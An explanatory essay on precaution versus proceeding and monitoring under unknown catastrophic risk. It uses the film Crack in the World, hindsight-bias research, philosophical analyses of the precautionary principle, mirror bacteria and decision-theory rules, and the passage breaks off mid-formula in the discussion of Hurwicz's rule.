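# Precaution or proceed and monitor: deciding about technologies whose catastrophic risks are not understood

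## The choice, and the fictional project used to illustrate it

Governments, companies and research teams sometimes have to decide about a new technology before anyone understands the worst it could do. The benefits are usually easy to describe, but the danger may be only one specialist's hypothesis, or a general unease about harm for which nobody has yet proposed a mechanism. This problem has arisen with physics experiments, engineered organisms, climate interventions and advanced artificial intelligence.

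Precaution means restricting an activity because it might cause serious harm, before anyone has established that it does. Proceeding and monitoring means starting or expanding the activity while watching for signs of harm, with the intention of stopping if they appear. Under precaution, people go without the activity's benefits for as long as the restriction lasts, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Proceeding avoids that loss, but it protects people only if the signs appear before the worst of the harm and stopping still helps at that point. Many policies combine the two. A drug trial, for example, restricts a medicine to a few patients and monitors them.

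### Terms

The difficulty of the choice depends partly on what the decision-makers know. In a case of *known risk*, they can list the possible outcomes and use evidence to give each a probability. For example, an insurer with decades of fire records can estimate how many wooden houses in a district will burn next year. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, they can list the possible outcomes but have no justified probabilities for them, like someone drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. An *unknown unknown* is a danger missing from the list because nobody has thought of it, such as a forgotten mine shaft under the house of someone who has insured against fire, flood and theft.

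Three other terms describe the loss. A *tail risk* is a possible outcome that is improbable, or of unknown probability, and far worse than the usual ones, such as the collapse of a dam that has stood for a century above a town. *Irreversibility* means that what was lost can never be restored, as when the last copy of a manuscript burns. *Ruin* is a loss after which no recovery and no further trial is possible. A gambler who stakes everything he owns on a favourable bet and loses cannot take the next one. The loss of the manuscript is irreversible but is not ruin, because the library can go on collecting and buy a better alarm. A policy of learning from mistakes can work after a loss like the library's, but not after ruin, because there is no later trial in which to apply the lesson.

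### Project Inner Space

In the 1965 film *Crack in the World*, directed by Andrew Marton, a project runs into several of these dangers at once. Project Inner Space is an international scheme in Tanganyika, East Africa, to drill down to magma and use its heat as a practically unlimited source of energy. When the film opens, the drilling has stopped. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *An entertaining sci-fi film that is great fun to watch* (2025), a thin layer above the magma has held the team up for 17 weeks, because no drill will cut it and conventional explosives are useless. The barrier is two miles down, according to Classic Film & TV Cafe's *There's a Crack...in the World!* (2014). The head of the project, the Nobel laureate Dr Stephen Sorenson, wants to break through with a nuclear warhead on a missile that hangs over the bore hole. Some reviewers call the device atomic and others thermonuclear.

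Sorenson is sure of his plan. He is dying of cancer, and his doctor has agreed to keep this from everyone, including Sorenson's wife Maggie, who works on the project. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, he learns just before the firing that treatment has failed. In his review, *Crack in the World*, David L. Vineyard describes Sorenson as wanting one last triumph in his own name.

The chief geologist, Dr Ted Rampion, opposes the plan. He hypothesises that years of underground nuclear tests have weakened the crust and left fissures in it, some leading to a major fault, and that a detonation at such a depth will force them open. He predicts that if the Macedo Trench splits under the ocean, magma will meet sea water along a crack a thousand miles long, and earthquakes and tidal waves will follow. Moria Reviews and Classic Film & TV Cafe give shorter accounts of the same argument.

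Sir Charles Eggerston and his fellow commissioners, whom reviewers variously place at the United Nations, at UNESCO or in government, decide whether the project can go ahead. Rampion is away when they visit. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta calls his absence convenient, and The Magnificent 60s' *Crack in the World* (2023) says that Sorenson arranged it. Sorenson therefore presents Rampion's objection himself and tries to refute it with a hammer, a source of heat and some panes of strengthened glass. He argues that the heat of the explosion will melt a way through the barrier without the shock that Rampion fears. The commissioners approve. But the demonstration hardly addresses Rampion's objection, because he was worried about a crust that already had fissures in it, and a pane of strengthened glass is a poor model of such a crust.

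Rampion returns to find the warhead in place and the commissioners gone. He asks Sorenson, "What's the hurry, Stephen? Can't you wait for another Nobel Prize?", then resigns and takes his research notes to London. Sir Charles hears him out and telephones the project, but Sorenson ignores the call and fires the missile. Only Sci-Fi Film Fiesta mentions the ignored call, but Vineyard also says the missile goes off while Rampion is rushing to London.

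Magma rises to the surface, as Sorenson predicted. Rampion accepts that he seems to have been wrong, and Sorenson invites him back. Reviewers differ on how long the success lasts. Moria Reviews says reports of earthquakes arrive immediately after the detonation, and Classic Film & TV Cafe puts the first quake within minutes. In Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, Rampion has time to return from London before a herd of animals starts to move strangely and news of earthquakes arrives. TCM's *Crack in the World* describes the scientists' happiness as short-lived, which fits either version.

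Rampion plots the earthquakes and finds that they follow the fault, as he had predicted. The Magnificent 60s notes that Sorenson at first denies that his experiment is the cause. He concedes when Rampion takes a submersible to the floor of the Indian Ocean and photographs magma boiling out of a chasm. According to Classic Film & TV Cafe, the crack is moving at three miles an hour. Sir Charles asks Rampion how he knows that it will stop at the end of the fault, and Rampion says he doesn't know.

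Rampion, now in command, lowers a second nuclear device into a volcano in the crack's path. The explosion is meant to open a hole wide enough to stop the crack. For a while everybody thinks it has worked, but the explosion has only diverted the crack. *Crack in the World* (Erickson, 2025) describes how it doubles back along another fault line and heads for the bore hole where it began. When the ends meet, about 20,000 square miles of the Earth's surface fly into space and become a second moon. Sorenson, who stayed behind to record the event, dies. The Earth survives, though nobody in the film had been able to guarantee that it would.

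### Who knew what, and when

A fair judgement of the decision needs a line between what the characters knew before the firing and what they found out afterwards.

| Matter | Before the firing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier | Everyone knew that 17 weeks of drilling had failed | The device broke it |
| Rampion's hypothesis | The commissioners voted on Sorenson's version of it; Sir Charles heard Rampion's own too late | The earthquakes followed the fault |
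| Sorenson's illness | Sorenson and his doctor knew | Maggie learned of it after the second device |
| The hydrogen | Nobody knew | Sorenson and Rampion inferred it from old test records |
| Where the crack would end | Nobody knew | It closed on itself at the bore hole |

The hydrogen matters most here. After the crack opens, Sorenson and Rampion review spectrographic data and run films of earlier nuclear detonations in reverse. They conclude that the warhead set off a fusion explosion in a huge underground reservoir of hydrogen, with far more force than Sorenson had calculated. Nobody's model included the reservoir, not even Rampion's, so his warning was right about the outcome but missed part of the cause.

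If Sorenson had taken the warning seriously, surveyed the fissures from the old tests and found them harmless, he would have fired into the same hydrogen with a clearer conscience. The commissioners recognized that the crust might crack but had no justified probability for it, which is Knightian uncertainty. The hydrogen was an unknown unknown, and disproving the stated reason for a warning does not remove such a danger. A warning still deserves less weight once its stated reason is disproved, because one route to disaster has been ruled out.

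The plot does not settle how good Rampion's hypothesis was, either. The path of the crack supports it. But the explosion that opened the crack was much larger than the one he had argued against, and his own remedy failed even though he knew about the hydrogen by then. The plot does not show whether the planned explosion would have split the fault without the hydrogen.

### What a story can establish

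That question has no answer, because there was no fault and no explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, describes catching himself in the same mistake. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited one of the novelist Vernor Vinge's characters, a very advanced traveller who did not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the hardware had never existed. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict the man that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best forecast.

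Yudkowsky wrote the essay because people kept answering his remarks about advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films as if they were records of real events on another planet, rather than prophecies, and wondered whether the same thing would happen here. One of his objections is that stories have no probability distributions. A storyteller has to choose each event and detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes or say "I don't know".

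The needs of the plot also bias those choices. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that films do not show humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning because, however probable that might be, it would not be much fun to watch. Similarly, a film in which Rampion predicts catastrophe, the magma flows and nothing else happens would have no story for its second half, so screenwriters have a strong reason to vindicate the character who warns, whatever the record of real warnings. The screenwriters were also free to invent details. Erickson, drawing on a commentary by the screenwriter Gary Gerani, reports that the first draft of the script had nuclear bombs going into a dozen volcanoes. Geology placed few limits on the script, since the film came before scientists had adopted plate tectonics, and Moria Reviews singles out the exploding hydrogen as the film's silliest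 piece of science. The ending is therefore no evidence of how often people who warn of catastrophe are right. Estimating that would require counting real warnings, including the forgotten ones that came to nothing.

Stories also influence which questions people ask. Yudkowsky explains this by measuring evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. He treats the scenario of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, in effect one possibility among 2^100. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow the field to four (2^100 ÷ 2^98 = 4) and make the scenario worth considering by name, and only a handful more to bring it close to certainty. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the scenario in the first place. Somebody who begins by asking whether a deep explosion could crack the Earth has skipped that stage and taken the scenario from a screenplay.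 A real drilling project might face a far greater danger that has never appeared in one.

A fictional story can still show the structure of a decision. In *Crack in the World*, a project promises a large benefit, an untested hypothesis predicts that it might cause a disaster, and the man who makes the final decision has a hidden reason to hurry. Readers can work out what follows from these conditions without believing the events happened, much as they can learn a method from a textbook problem with invented numbers.

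### Hindsight

Viewers know how the film ends, and that changes how they judge characters who don't. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes experiments that measured this effect. He writes in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work. Critics of what happened at Pearl Harbor had blamed a naval commander for missing signals that were lost in noise.

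In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Others dealt with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two patients in therapy. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the four groups.

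Students who read no ending gave a British victory a mean probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. The odds rose from about 0.51 to 1.34, a factor of 2.6. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the mean probability of a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, making 24 such comparisons. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised its mean probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds rose by a mean factor of 1.96, and they rose most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

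The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Viewers of the film are likely to treat Rampion's fissures the same way, as the fact that any sensible commissioner would have focused on.

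Trying to ignore the ending did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 statistics students the endings and asked them to answer as if they did not know them. The students overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people overestimated what others had known.

Fischhoff grants that some of the rise in probability could be sound reasoning. A judge who has seen four such wars, two of them Gurkha victories, may reasonably go above 50 percent after hearing of another Gurkha victory. But his students raised their estimates for false endings as well as true ones. A film's ending is always invented, so it gives viewers no reason to think such a crack is more likely.

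FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a mean effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not reproduce the original result. Later research has found hindsight bias in many other settings, so its existence looks more certain than the sizes Fischhoff measured.

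Baron and Hershey (1988), in their work on outcome bias, point out that people may think less of a decision just because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what chances the decision-maker faced. One way to guard against this is to imagine a different ending and check which criticisms still apply. If the magma had flowed and no earthquakes had followed, the commissioners would still have voted on Rampion's objection without hearing him, relying on a glass model that left out the weakness he was worried about. Sorenson would still have hidden his reason for haste and left the telephone unanswered. Nobody can fairly blame him for the hydrogen in either version.

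## What the precautionary principle requires

Governments wrote the precautionary principle for warnings that nobody has proved or disproved, like the fictional one the commissioners faced in *Crack in the World*. Roughly, it requires people to take measures against a serious harm even if scientists have not yet established that an activity causes it. Ahteensuu's *In Dubio Pro Natura?* (2008) contrasts this with the older practice of trial and error, in which regulators stepped in only after scientists had proved that an activity caused damage.

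There is no single agreed wording. Three texts dominate the discussion, and they ask for different things.

### The main texts

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the declaration's Principle 15 in full. Under that principle, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for governments to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. States are to apply this approach according to their capabilities, so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

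The Wingspread Statement came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautionary measures even if some cause-and-effect relationships "are not fully established scientifically", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Decisions must be open and democratic, include the affected parties, and examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The commissioners broke these procedural rules before weighing any evidence, because they heard the case against the project only from the man who wanted to carry it out.

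In 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how its officials should use the principle. They may invoke it when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is too limited for a full risk assessment. Any measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with what regulators have done in similar cases. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as evidence comes in, and decide who must produce it. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes the Commission's approach as moderate, meaning that an uncertain threat of severe and irreversible damage is a reason for precaution but doesn't justify every precaution regardless of cost. The paper adds that such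 attempts to settle the wording have not produced agreement.

### Weak and strong versions

A weak version of the principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Read strictly, Principle 15 stops a government from postponing cost-effective measures because the science is unsettled, but lets it postpone them for other reasons. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they don't give uncertainty as their justification. Sorenson would have had little trouble complying, because he claimed to have refuted the objection about Rampion's fissures with his panes of glass, rather than asking the commissioners to disregard the fissures as unproven.

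The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions trivial, because everybody already accepts that absolute proof is too much to ask. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), where he reads the weak version as a rule about which decision rules to use. On his reading, it does not settle whether a regulator should limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, but it does rule out any method that yields no decision whenever the science is uncertain, such as refusing to set a limit until every probability is known. Sunstein's complaint is fair when applied to the bare wording of Principle 15, but much less so when applied to Steel's reading, because some regulators do wait for that kind of certainty.

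Under a strong version, whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe before starting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as requiring the proponent to support a safety claim to some fixed standard, where previously an opponent had to show danger to some fixed standard. This is more modest than the demand for certainty that critics often take it to be, which nobody could meet. Requiring a company to demonstrate that a chemical is safe before selling it also forces the company to investigate, whereas it can gain by not investigating if it may sell the chemical until somebody proves it harmful.

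Sorenson would then have had to survey the fissures before the commissioners arrived, and a glass model would not have been enough. Even this burden of proof would not have covered the hydrogen, because people can only test for dangers somebody has thought of.

### Manson's three conditions

The labels "weak" and "strong" combine several separate choices. The philosopher Neil Manson separated them in 2002, and Turner and Hartzell built on his analysis. Every version of the principle has three parts: a damage condition, which describes the harm that matters; a knowledge condition, which sets how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy, which can be anything from a ban to funding research on alternatives. Changing any of the three can change what the principle requires for Project Inner Space.

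| Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Verdict on firing the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The harm is merely possible | Ban | Forbidden, even if Rampion had never spoken |
| Catastrophe | Someone can describe a credible mechanism | Suspend the firing and survey the crust | Suspended on Rampion's hypothesis alone |
| Catastrophe | Observations support the mechanism | Suspend the firing and survey the crust | Allowed until somebody finds the fissures |
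| Catastrophe | Scientists have established the cause | Ban | Allowed, because the proof arrives with the earthquakes |
| Any harm | There is some threat of it | Some precaution, left open | Allowed with almost any safeguard, such as clearing the site |

The damage condition matters more than it may seem. Rampion predicted a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but not the ruin of humanity. If the commissioners had reserved precaution for threats of ruin, his warning would not have been enough to justify it, even if they had believed him completely. Under that rule, the relevant question would have been whether the crack would stop, which Sir Charles asked only after the firing.

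The knowledge condition determines how much evidence Rampion needed. He needed none if mere possibility is enough, and he probably had enough if the condition is a credible mechanism. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent and precision. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be very improbable. Rampion based his argument on past nuclear tests and an already mapped fault, and he made a definite prediction. But he had no measurements of the fissures, so he would not have met a condition that required observations.

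SEHN convened the Wingspread meeting, but its own explanation of the principle requires more evidence than the meeting's statement does. *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for action when "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" gives good reason to believe that something may be harmful. Its example is the smokers who quit as the evidence on lung cancer grew, without waiting for the dispute to end, and they had far more evidence than one geologist's hypothesis.

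Turner and Hartzell argue that the knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of harm is needed to trigger the principle, causes problems whether it is weak or strict. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity triggers the principle, and people's first impressions of harm have often been wrong. For years people believed that forest fires always damage the environment, until ecologists found otherwise. But if regulators require a lot of evidence, the principle doesn't work under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was written for.

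One way to choose a setting is to compare the two possible mistakes. A false positive treats a harmless activity as dangerous, and a false negative treats a dangerous one as harmless. In ordinary research, scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false finding can mislead later work. Many defenders of precaution want regulators to worry more about false negatives. For the commissioners, a false positive would have meant some months of surveying and a delay to a new source of energy, while a false negative meant the crack. When the mistakes are that unequal, a credible mechanism for harm seems reason enough for a delay. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, which would make a false positive far more harmful.

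The economist Alan Randall builds this connection into his general form of the principle. When the evidence for a threat is stronger than some level E, and the threat is more serious than some level T, regulators should use a remedy more potent than some level R. He prefers remedies that also produce evidence, and he accepts weaker evidence of danger when a remedy is likely to do so. Surveying the crust would have been a good example of such a remedy.

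The remedy is also ambiguous. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size and repairing it afterwards. For Project Inner Space, these might have meant not firing the warhead, finding a gentler way through the barrier, moving people away from the coasts, and having a plan for closing a crack. All four are precautions in some sense, but the last three require some understanding of the danger, which people lack in these cases. Rampion's second device was a repair designed by the person who understood the crack best, and it only diverted the crack. Not firing the warhead would have prevented the crack whether or not anyone understood the fissures or knew about the hydrogen.

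### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the principle starts from the fact that abstaining can also cause harm. Manson raised it against the version in the first row of the table, which he called the catastrophe principle. He compared that version to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The usual reply to the wager is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe out of caution. Similarly, cancelling Project Inner Space might lead to a war over the last of the oil. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to ban the project, it is also enough to ban cancelling it.

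Sunstein attacks a broader, strong version of the principle, which would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Since regulation also carries possible risks, this version would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention a plausible example, the concern that banning pesticides in developing countries could spread malaria.

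Part of this is easy to answer. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and Randall points out that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. A regulator can also ignore risks below some minimum level of evidence. But Steel shows that a minimum doesn't remove the problem, because the evidence that a precaution causes harm may also meet it. He also rejects the philosopher Per Sandin's suggestion that precautions always relate to one danger in a given context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, Sandin would set aside the chance that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But a hospital deciding on its general practice has no good reason to ignore that risk.

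Steel's own answer is to restrict how the principle can legitimately be used. He starts from the weak version, that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The regulator then fills in Manson's three conditions for the case at hand, subject to two tests that together make up what Steel calls proportionality. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires the regulator to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

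To apply this, the regulator first picks a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm, then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent result. For Project Inner Space, with catastrophe as the harm, requiring only that harm be possible gives an inconsistent result, since a delay might also end in catastrophe. The next condition up requires a credible mechanism. Rampion described one for the firing, but nobody described one by which a few months of surveying would cause a disaster. The hurry came from Sorenson's illness. Steel's reply therefore works in this case, because this version of the principle recommends a delay without also recommending against it, and efficiency favours a delay over a permanent ban.

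It also does fairly well with pesticides. If there is good evidence that a pesticide harms health, and equally good evidence that banning it would cause deaths from malaria, a total ban fails the consistency test. A ban on farm use that still allowed mosquito control might pass. The principle still recommends something, and considering the objection has helped us find a better precaution.

The reply is less helpful when every available option has a credible route to catastrophe. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of using nuclear power to obtain energy without adding to climate change. Someone might describe a believable disaster on either side. A stricter knowledge condition might distinguish the options, but if the evidence is equally good for both disasters, no version of the principle can consistently recommend either option. Steel accepts this consequence,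 saying that if no version could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, then the principle could not justify it. His reply answers the charge that the principle contradicts itself, but leaves some of the hardest decisions to other rules.

The procedure also leaves some room for manipulation, because its result depends heavily on the safety target. An energy ministry that set its target as "no severe shortage of power" could use the same procedure to argue against Rampion's delay, if it had evidence that a shortage was coming. Steel's tests would reveal the conflict between the two targets but wouldn't determine which should come first.

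### Peterson's proof of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson attacked the principle differently in 2006. He claimed to prove that, as a rule for choosing between actions, it conflicts with other things reasonable people want from such a rule. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the proof and disputes three of its four premises.

Peterson imagines someone choosing between acts, such as using a pesticide or not using it. Each act leads to one outcome or another, depending on facts that the person doesn't know. The person can compare how likely the outcomes are, but has no numerical probabilities for them. Some outcomes are "fatal", which means only that they are bad enough to fall below a cut-off. The four premises of his stronger theorem are these:

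- *The precautionary principle.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the other one. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *The Archimedean condition.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but nonfatal one more likely, some non-negligible drop in the likelihood of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for it.
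- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the facts are, the other is not preferred to it.
- *Total order.* A person can rank any two acts, never prefers each to the other, and prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C.

Peterson proved that nobody can consistently hold all four premises. He rejected the first because he thought the other three were reasonable. He had intended the first to be so weak that every supporter of precaution would have to accept it.

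Numbers make the main clash easier to see. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a table adapted from Steel:

| Gain | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original act | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability under the changed act | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The changed act's smaller chance of the best gain lowers its average by 0.5, and its smaller chance of the worst loss raises its average by 0.5. Both acts therefore average zero, and someone who follows the Archimedean condition in this way is indifferent between them. Now suppose that −10 is the only fatal outcome, and that the difference between 0.25 and 0.15 is large enough to matter. The precautionary premise then requires a strict preference for the changed act, which contradicts that indifference.

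Boyer-Kassem first objects that the person in Peterson's proof must be able to list all the possible outcomes. The proof therefore cannot cover unknown unknowns, which is where many writers think precaution matters most. Andy Stirling and David Gee, for instance, point to the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and to the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people, both of which came as surprises. The hydrogen in *Crack in the World* would be another example.

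Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, replies that the list of outcomes can be vague and open to revision, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one. This doubt is persuasive for a rule for choosing between particular acts, since regulators who restrict a technology because it may hold surprises must at least think that surprises are more likely with it than without it.

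Boyer-Kassem's second complaint is about the Archimedean condition, under which a change in benefits can be balanced against a change in the chance of a fatal outcome. Peterson himself describes the idea behind precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the potential benefit is enormous. Anyone who believes this already rejects the Archimedean condition. The proof therefore shows a conflict between two opposite views about trade-offs, and supporters of precaution can refuse the condition. Boyer-Kassem also objects to weighing economic gains in one place against deaths in another, which the condition seems to allow.

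Suppose one drilling plan would supply a continent with energy, and another would supply only a village but with a slightly lower chance of disaster. A person who allows no trade-offs between risk and benefit must choose the village plan whenever the difference in risk is large enough to count, however much energy is lost. Some people will accept this when the disaster is ruin, but far fewer would accept it when the disaster would kill ten people. Refusing trade-offs is therefore more plausible the higher the cut-off for "fatal" is set.

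His third complaint is about Peterson's version of the principle, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and a repair team that can use one of two methods, X or Y. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 36 percent chance that both methods work, a 16 percent chance of a fault that makes Y kill the team, and eight other possible faults, each with a chance of about 6 percent, that would make X kill the team. Y is then fatal in 16 percent of cases and X in 48 percent, so any sensible person would choose Y. Under Peterson's version, the team would compare 16 percent with 6 and choose X. If the eight faults were described as one, the team would compare 16 percent with 48 and choose Y, but the choice should not depend on how the same possibilities are grouped.

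This is a good reason to reject Peterson's wording, but it is less clear that it saves the principle. Boyer-Kassem conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a rule that considered all the fatal outcomes would be coherent. The obvious repair is to compare the total chance of a fatal outcome under each act. But the example with the gains has only one fatal outcome, so the totals are still 0.25 and 0.15 and the rule still conflicts with the Archimedean condition. Most of the defence therefore depends on Boyer-Kassem's second complaint.

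Stewart has since tried to block that defence too. He generalises both of Peterson's theorems to cases where people cannot compare every pair of outcomes or say which of two events is more likely. One of his results needs only two premises. The first is that, other things being equal, it is better to make a bad outcome less likely. The second is a version of the precautionary principle with an extra clause saying that if two acts are equally likely to be fatal, neither rules out the other. These premises conflict when, for example, two ways of drilling have the same chance of disaster but one is more likely to deliver plenty of energy. Under the first premise only that one is acceptable, but under the extra clause both are.

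Supporters of precaution can easily avoid this problem by dropping the extra clause. When the danger is equal, they can choose based on the energy, and Stewart grants that they might. His generalisation of the other theorem doesn't use the clause, so it is the more serious challenge. It relies on a weakened Archimedean condition, which people who reject all trade-offs with catastrophe can still reject. The proofs show that supporters cannot treat precaution as a strict rule and also trade small risks of catastrophe against ordinary benefits, but they have not shown that precaution is irrational.

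### The principle as a political rule

Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating the principle as a limit on the risks people may impose on others without consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar agree with critics that putting safety before gains is not always rational, because people may have good reasons to take great risks themselves, as heroes do. Playing Russian roulette may be acceptable for someone who thinks the prize is worth the risk, but nobody may play it with the gun at another person's head without that person's consent, however small the chance of death.

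They therefore treat precaution as a political obligation, which holds unless it conflicts with another political obligation. Societies want to avoid imposing such risks while they pursue other goals. Sorenson was free to risk his own life by staying near the bore hole, but the people living around the Indian Ocean had not agreed to risk theirs. On this view, no formula produces the decision, and an official who appeals to precaution has to make an argument that others can examine and answer.

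Treating precaution as a political obligation makes Peterson's proof less damaging, because such an obligation doesn't have to rank every possible act. But it also gives less guidance. Munthe observes that precaution and the lack of it both have drawbacks, and that somebody still has to decide which drawbacks are acceptable.

### Mirror bacteria

Manson's three conditions can be applied to mirror bacteria, a technology that does not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such cells, called in *Science* for nobody to create one.

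For mirror bacteria, the damage condition was about as severe as any could be. Scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, spreading through many ecosystems with no obvious way to stop them. Their evidence was a mechanism drawn from known biology. Immune systems detect many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Nobody has seen such an infection because no mirror bacteria exist, and the scientists thought making one was at least a decade away.

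The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted research aimed at creating them to stop, and funders to refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They didn't accept built-in safeguards as a substitute for stopping. They would let work continue on mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines. This is a strong version of the principle because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

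Sceptics object that the danger is inferred and has never been observed, and that a mirror bacterium might find too little usable food to spread far. Some chemists also worry that limits on mirror organisms will restrict mirror molecules too. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks, where scientists discussed how far research should be allowed to go.

The first objection would defeat the proposal only if the knowledge condition required observations, which people could get only by making the organism. If the condition requires a credible mechanism instead, the scientists have a better case than Rampion had, because laboratories have studied many of the steps in their argument separately. The proposal also does well on Steel's tests. Giving up mirror bacteria would mean losing some knowledge and perhaps some useful products, but nobody has described a credible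 way for this to cause a catastrophe. The proposal limits the loss by leaving mirror molecules unrestricted, so the chemists' worry is about where to draw the line and is not a reason to build the organism. Researchers can also test parts of the warning without creating anything that reproduces, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins.

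## Decision rules when the chance of catastrophe is unknown

Decision theorists have more exact rules than the precautionary principle for choosing when nobody knows the chances. Each rule starts from a table showing the result of each option in each possible state of the world. The table below uses invented numbers to show these results for Project Inner Space. A higher number means a better result for everyone affected.

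| Option | Crust is sound | Crust is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Test first | 80 | −10 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

Testing first means surveying the crust and firing the warhead only if the crust is sound. The survey costs 10, and the delay costs another 10 if the project goes ahead. The table assumes that the survey is always right, but any real survey can be wrong.

### Four rules

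Someone who follows *maximin* picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −10,000 for firing, −10 for testing and 0 for abandoning, so the commissioners would abandon the project. They would give up a possible gain of 80 to avoid a possible loss of 10. They would do the same if the gain were 80 million, because only each option's worst result counts under this rule.

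Under *minimax regret*, the commissioners choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best one available in the same state. If the crust is sound, firing is best, so the regret is 20 for testing and 100 for abandoning. If the crust is weak, abandoning is best, so the regret is 10,000 for firing and 10 for testing. The largest regret is 20 for testing, 100 for abandoning and 10,000 for firing, so the commissioners would test first.

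Oddly, under minimax regret, an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose an engineer offers to pump cement into the crust, which would lose 500 if the crust is sound but gain 200 if it is weak, by preventing natural earthquakes. The largest regret for this plan is 600, so the commissioners would reject it. But the plan raises the best available result on a weak crust from 0 to 200, which raises the largest regret to 210 for testing and 200 for abandoning. The commissioners would now abandon the project.

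The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that counts the best result as well as the worst. The chooser gives the best result a weight *a* between 0 and 1, gives the worst result the remaining weight, and adds the two:

- Fire now: 100a − 10,000(1 − a) = 10,100a − 10,000
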